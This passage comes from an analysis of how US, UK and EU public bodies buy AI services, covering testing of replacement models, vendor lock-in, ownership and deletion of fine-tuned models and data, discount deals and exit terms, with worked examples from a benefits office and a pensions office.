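An audit for compliance is narrower than GSA's right to run benchmarks, but if the annex sets an accuracy figure, an auditor can hardly check it without running the system. Buyers should therefore write down how often they may test, on which version, with whose data and who pays. An outside audit of an AI system can be expensive, and a small municipality that has to pay the full cost may never use its right.

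For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the provider to collect and analyse performance information throughout the system's life, and the public body to monitor the system in use and report serious problems to the provider. This is a good division of labour, because the provider sees many customers while the public body sees what happens to its own clients. But neither the Act nor the EU model clauses give the public body a trial period with a new model before the old one is withdrawn.

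### Testing schedules and guidance in the UK

The AI DPS offers buyers separate order schedules on implementation and testing, benchmarking, and transparency reports. The benchmarking schedule is mainly for comparing the supplier's prices with those for similar services, so that the buyer can see whether it still gets good value, rather than for testing a live model. The transparency reports cover contract matters such as charges and the supplier's performance, and do not explain how a model reaches its answers.

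Under the implementation and testing schedule, the supplier prepares a test strategy and test plans for the buyer's approval, the parties agree success criteria, and the buyer can send witnesses to the tests. If the system meets the criteria, the buyer issues a certificate, which can trigger a payment. This is ordinary acceptance testing for an IT project. It works well for a system that stays the same, but does little if the supplier replaces the model a year after the buyer issues the certificate.

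The core terms also let the buyer audit the supplier's records and its compliance with the contract. As in the EU, how useful an audit is depends on what the supplier promised. A buyer that specified a maximum error rate can ask for evidence that the system meets it, but one that ordered only "an AI summarisation service" has little to audit beyond invoices and security arrangements.

*Guidelines for AI procurement* advises buyers to plan for the system's whole life and to make it auditable from development through to use. The AI Playbook tells public bodies to monitor for bias, invented answers and drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. A buyer who follows this good advice will write test access and change notices into the order contract, but neither document provides a draft term that specifies a number of days.

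### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to summarise claims for its caseworkers. Halfway through the contract, the supplier decides to replace the model with a major new version. The new summaries read better, but the office wants to know whether they leave out facts that could change a decision.

An American office under the GSA clause should get the new model and its documentation at least 30 days before the old one is withdrawn, if the supplier controls the replacement and its reasonable efforts to provide them in time succeed. The office can then run both models, set up as its caseworkers would use them, on its own test claims. If the old model omits an important fact in 2% of summaries and the new one does so in 4%, the office needs about 1,100 claims for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance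 level. Running both models on the same claims can reduce that number. But if a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a summary against the file, checking 1,100 takes over 180 hours. Collecting test claims only after the notice arrives may use up the whole notice period. If the office already has a set of claims marked with the facts each summary must contain, it can automate much of the checking.

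If the new model fails, the office can suspend its use and go back to reading the files. The accounts of the clause do not describe a right to keep the old model, so any real power to refuse the new one has to come from the order. For example, the order could include the performance standards and return to an earlier version that M-25-22 encourages. But the office cannot return to the old model if the supplier's own provider has shut it down. It would then have to accept the new model, find another or leave the supplier.

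A European office must first decide which rules apply. The AI Act lists systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but exempts some that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they don't profile people. A system that writes plain summaries might qualify for the exemption, but one that flags claimants as unreliable almost certainly would not. If the system is high-risk, the Act requires a new conformity assessment when replacing the model is a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under the full form of the EU model clauses, the office can also demand updated documentation, audit the supplier's compliance, and insist on correction if the new model misses the accuracy level in the annex. But unless the parties have added a notice period, the office may learn of the replacement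 only afterwards, and it has no fixed period for comparing the two models.

A British office that used the AI DPS has to rely on the wording of its order contract when the supplier changes the model. The standard schedules give it no 30-day overlap, and its acceptance certificate covers the old model. If the contract describes only a summarisation service, the supplier can argue that a better model is a better way of providing it, and the office may not learn of the change until a caseworker notices that the summaries look different. If the contract names the model, replacing it changes the contract, so a supplier that switches without the office's written agreement is in breach. The office can make its agreement conditional on a test with its own claims.

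## Protection against dependence on one supplier

A right to reject a supplier's new model is worth little if the buyer cannot easily change supplier. Vendor lock-in occurs when a buyer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave because switching is too expensive or difficult. In AI contracts, this can happen for several reasons. The supplier may hold the buyer's data in a format that other products cannot read. It may own custom work that the buyer paid for, such as a model trained on the buyer's letters. The buyer's programmers may have connected the system to a case database through an interface that no competitor offers. Staff have learned how the system behaves, and sometimes only the supplier's employees know why an instruction is worded oddly. The buyer may also lose a discount if it moves part of its work elsewhere.

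Buyers worried about dependence on one supplier tend to ask for ownership, the legal right to control a thing and decide who may use it. Ownership does not guarantee portability, the ability to move data, models or configurations to another supplier in a usable form. A buyer can own a fine-tuned model (a general model trained further on the buyer's examples) and still be unable to move it, because fine-tuning often produces only a small file of adjustments that works with one base model on the supplier's servers. A buyer that runs an open-weight model can copy it to another data centre without owning it. Interoperability, the ability of two systems to exchange and use information while both are running, does not guarantee portability either. An assistant may work smoothly with the buyer's case database for years even though its settings and history can never leave the supplier's platform.

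### OMB's instructions on lock-in and pricing

M-24-18, the short-lived Biden memo, asked agencies to use their contracts to limit lock-in, mainly through interoperability, portable data and models, and transparent pricing. This part largely survived the change of administration. M-25-22 requires agencies to include terms on lock-in in their AI contracts where applicable. It lists four kinds of protection: knowledge transfer from the vendor, portability of data and models, rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. But these protections "can vary", so an agency could probably comply by including a paragraph on pricing, without securing any right to move its model.

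The memo also covers the period before the contract. Agencies should use product demonstrations to look for anything that would make it hard to change vendors, such as a storage format that would force a new vendor to convert all the data or build a second store. Their internal processes should ensure that the components needed to run and monitor a system remain available for as long as the agency may need them.

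In footnote 25, Vought suggests that agencies favour bidders who avoid certain pricing practices:

- bulk pricing arrangements;
- tying, where a customer must take one product to get another;
- steering arrangements, which push customers towards particular products;
- minimum spend requirements;
- fixed contract lengths, exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending on one vendor or group of vendors;
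- self-preferencing, where a vendor favours its own products over those of businesses that depend on it.

He also favours uniform, public prices and vendors who explain how their subcontractors affect the price. He offers these as example criteria for scoring bids and does not ban any of the practices. Taken literally, the list counts a volume discount against a bidder, which is odd advice for agencies whose main advantage as customers is their size.

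A later memo, M-26-10 of 31 March 2026, may do more for price transparency. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight* (2026) explains that new solicitations and contracts must require IT vendors to disclose their prices and how much agencies use their products, without limits on sharing this information between agencies. An agency can then find out whether another pays less for the same model. It can also see how many of its own licences are unused, which helps in a negotiation. However, agencies may word the requirement differently, and knowing that a competitor charges less doesn't reduce the cost of switching.

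M-25-22 gives agencies the least protection at the end of the contract. Once an agency decides not to extend, it should work with the vendor on the format of its data, any expiry of access and a plan for the transfer. These steps only carry out rights already in the contract, so an agency that did not negotiate those rights has to rely on the vendor's voluntary cooperation.

### Ownership and deletion under the GSA clause

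GSA has been more specific about ownership. According to Burr & Forman, its March draft let the supplier keep its base model, while the government claimed fine-tuned versions and retrieval indexes (the files that let a model search an agency's documents). Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* adds that government data included prompts, source documents and logs. The June draft still gave the government ownership of all data and custom developments, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, but it expressly protected the supplier's existing "Background Data".

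GSA widened the protection for suppliers' background data in the final text of its AI clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, background data now includes reference materials and knowledge bases that existed before the contract or were developed independently of it. This is fair to suppliers, but it can complicate an agency's exit. If a supplier adds its existing library of pension rules to an agency's document index, the library remains the supplier's property. The agency should have the supplier store the two separately from the start, because they will be harder to separate in the last month of the contract.

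When the contract closes, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom developments, and document the deletion in writing. Zava quotes the clause as covering "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies, backups and derivatives. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning so that software can find passages related to a question. GSA was right to name them because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from its embeddings.

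Deletion protects confidentiality, but the supplier must delete everything unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A contracting officer who does nothing could therefore lose a model that the agency paid for and owns. The agency should take its copies and check that they work on the new system before it allows the deletion.

Under GSA's clause, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only after a termination for cause, and Will reported that this liability is capped at 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order, the supplier owes at most $500,000, so if decommissioning costs $800,000, the agency pays the remaining $300,000. Crowell & Moring note that the June draft also required written notice and a chance to cure the fault before such a termination. An agency that leaves because a competitor is better, or because the contract has expired, should expect to pay for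 its own move.

### Exit terms in the UK

*Guidelines for AI procurement* puts lock-in under the same heading as black-box algorithms. This is sensible, because another supplier can take over a system only if it can understand how the system works. The guidelines recommend open standards and royalty-free licences.

The AI DPS gives the buyer more protection. Under its core terms, each side keeps the intellectual property it had before, and the buyer owns what the supplier creates under the contract. The buyer also receives a lasting licence to any of the supplier's older material it needs to use what it bought, including with a replacement supplier. These terms suit a custom-built case system but fit AI less well, because a company that improves one product with lessons from ten councils can't give each council ownership of the result. This is presumably why GCA offers special intellectual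 property terms for this market.

A buyer may reasonably let the supplier keep the improvements in return for a lower price. It should then make sure its licence outlasts the contract and that it can get a copy of whatever it has licensed. It needs the copy because, if a model runs only on the supplier's servers, even a perpetual licence is of no practical use once the supplier closes the account.

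The exit-management schedule is the most useful British protection against lock-in. If the buyer includes it in the order contract, the supplier must draw up an exit plan within three months of the start, keep a register of the assets and subcontracts behind the service, and help with the handover to a successor. The early deadline helps because a supplier is more cooperative in its third month than after it has lost a competition. However, the schedule comes from general contracts for services, so buyers have to specify for themselves which weights, prompts, indexes and logs the supplier will hand over, in which format and at what price.

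### The EU model clauses and the Data Act

Under the EU model clauses, the public body keeps the rights in data that it supplies and in data that the supplier creates or collects for it under the contract, including labelled or cleaned versions. The supplier keeps its own data sets but must let the public body use them as far as the contract requires. The public body can require the supplier to hand over the data sets and to destroy the public body's own data.

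The EU model clauses leave intellectual property in the AI system, termination charges and help with moving to another supplier to the main contract. A town could therefore recover every example used to fine-tune its model but have no right to the model. This loss is limited because the town can use the same examples to train another model.

The Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025, fills part of the gap by giving customers of cloud services, including public bodies, a right to move to another provider or to their own servers. The provider must include this right in the contract. Customers need to give no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge no more than their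 costs for switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing.

The right covers "exportable data", meaning the customer's inputs and outputs and the metadata from its use of the service. It excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, such as a proprietary base model and possibly a fine-tuned version of one. The customer can also take digital assets that it has a right to use independently of the provider it is leaving, which would usually include an open-weight model.

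The Act has other limits. It covers cloud services, so it doesn't apply to a model that the supplier has installed on the public body's own machines. Custom-built services are exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on switching charges, and the Act does not clearly prohibit a fee for ending a fixed-term contract early. It also doesn't guarantee that the new system will perform like the old one. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must help customers reach comparable functionality elsewhere, but providers of finished software need only offer open interfaces and export the data in a machine-readable format. Public bodies in the EU therefore have good statutory rights to their data, but they still need the main contract to cover the model, its documentation and the supplier's help.

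### Discounts and memoranda

While OMB was warning agencies about exclusive discounts, GSA was negotiating very large discounts. Under GSA's OneGov programme of government-wide deals with technology companies, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. These promotional prices had end dates. OpenAI moved from a flat fee to a usage-based discount in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic followed in October with 40% off usage charges and no minimum purchase.

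There is a good case for these deals. GSA can get a better price for the whole government than a small agency could get alone. Usage charges also spare agencies from paying for unused licences, and without a minimum purchase, an agency can try Claude on one task and stop. By footnote 25's standards, Anthropic's new offer does well on minimum spending, but a discount for government customers is not a uniform public price. Deals with several developers also let agencies compare models before they commit to one.

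One objection to these deals is that agencies come to depend on one assistant while the price is low. Staff get used to it, write instructions that suit it and connect it to their files, all at a price that is no guide to the later cost. Wilkinson describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" as the first deals ran out. The new pricing also makes bills hard to predict. She cites the analyst firm Gartner on how little vendors disclose about the way they count and bill usage, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, on how a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

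A discount and a high cost of moving can together keep an agency with its supplier. In an invented example, an agency pays $600,000 a year at 40% off. When the discount ends, the same use costs $1 million. A competitor offers an equally good service for $800,000, but the agency would have to spend $500,000 on new connections, testing and training. It would take two and a half years to recover that cost, which is too long when models last about a year, so the agency stays. If good exit terms had cut the cost of moving to $100,000, the agency would recover it in six months, and the first supplier would probably have offered a better price to keep the customer.

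A 40% discount with no minimum purchase therefore seems reasonable to accept, provided the agency budgets for the full price and keeps its work portable. The nearly free offers were riskier. Wilkinson's outlet, FedScoop, has also reported that the Department of Health and Human Services made an award to Anthropic without competition. Such awards deserve a check on whether an earlier cheap deal had made the alternatives look too expensive. This one doesn't prove that the department was locked in, since agencies can have other reasons to skip a competition.

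The UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, on cooperation in areas such as public services and AI security. The memoranda are not legally binding and award no contracts. One argument for them is that officials learn what the technology does before they spend much on it, with help from engineers whom few departments could afford to hire. The risk is that a company that helps a department define its problem will define it in terms of its own product. Competitors then bid against a supplier that already knows the staff and the data. The Procurement Act requires buyers to prevent early talks with suppliers from creating unfair advantages, but the knowledge a supplier gains from those talks is hard to offset.

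Knowledge transfer is the best protection against dependence on one supplier. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would build a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and the company said its engineers would work alongside civil servants so that the government could maintain the system itself. If that happens, it will reduce one of the main costs of changing supplier. But a memorandum of understanding gives the government no remedy if the company doesn't keep this promise, so the promise should be in the contract for the pilot.

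### Leaving after two years

A pensions office has used a hosted language model for two years to answer questions from its staff, and now wants to change supplier. It has a fine-tuned version of the supplier's proprietary model, a collection of prompts, an indexed store of documents and usage logs. Which of these it can take depends on the rules under which it bought the service.

| | US, under the GSA clause | UK, under the AI DPS | EU, under the model clauses and the Data Act |
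|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Probably owns the custom part, but not the base model | Owns new work by default, but needs a term that provides a copy | Depends on the main contract |
| Prompts | Yes, except the supplier's own earlier material | Yes, if staff wrote them or the supplier wrote them under the contract | Yes, as data the office put in |
| Document store | Documents and index, without the supplier's background data | Documents; the exit plan should name the index | Documents, and probably the index |
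| Usage logs | Questions and answers; technical records are doubtful | Government data; the exit plan should name technical records | Data and metadata from its own use, minus trade secrets |

The US entry on the fine-tuned model assumes that GSA kept the ownership terms of its June draft. The duty to delete fine-tuned weights along with other custom developments suggests that it did. Ownership of technical records is uncertain because GSA excluded "technical system-level generated information" from the definition of data outputs. The supplier may therefore own a record of how long each answer took, even where the clause restricts what the supplier can do with it.

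The fine-tuned weights are often the most expensive item but the least useful one to take, because they are adjustments to a base model the office doesn't have. The training examples are more valuable, because the new supplier can use them to adapt its own model. The office should ask for the final, corrected set, along with the test claims and the scoring rules.

Prompts are plain text and easy to copy, but instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another, so the office has to test them again. The new supplier also has to rebuild the document index from the original documents, because embeddings from one model are generally useless to another. This takes little computing time. It takes far longer to reconstruct information about the documents, such as which version of a rule was in force in 2025 and which staff may open a medical file. An export that omits this information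 is poor even if it includes every document.

The logs contain the questions that staff really ask, including those the old model got wrong, so the office can use them to build the test set for choosing its next supplier. It may also need them if a pensioner appeals against a decision from last year. They are easy to overlook because the new system can run without them. Logs contain personal data, so the office should keep only what it needs and set a date for deleting the rest.
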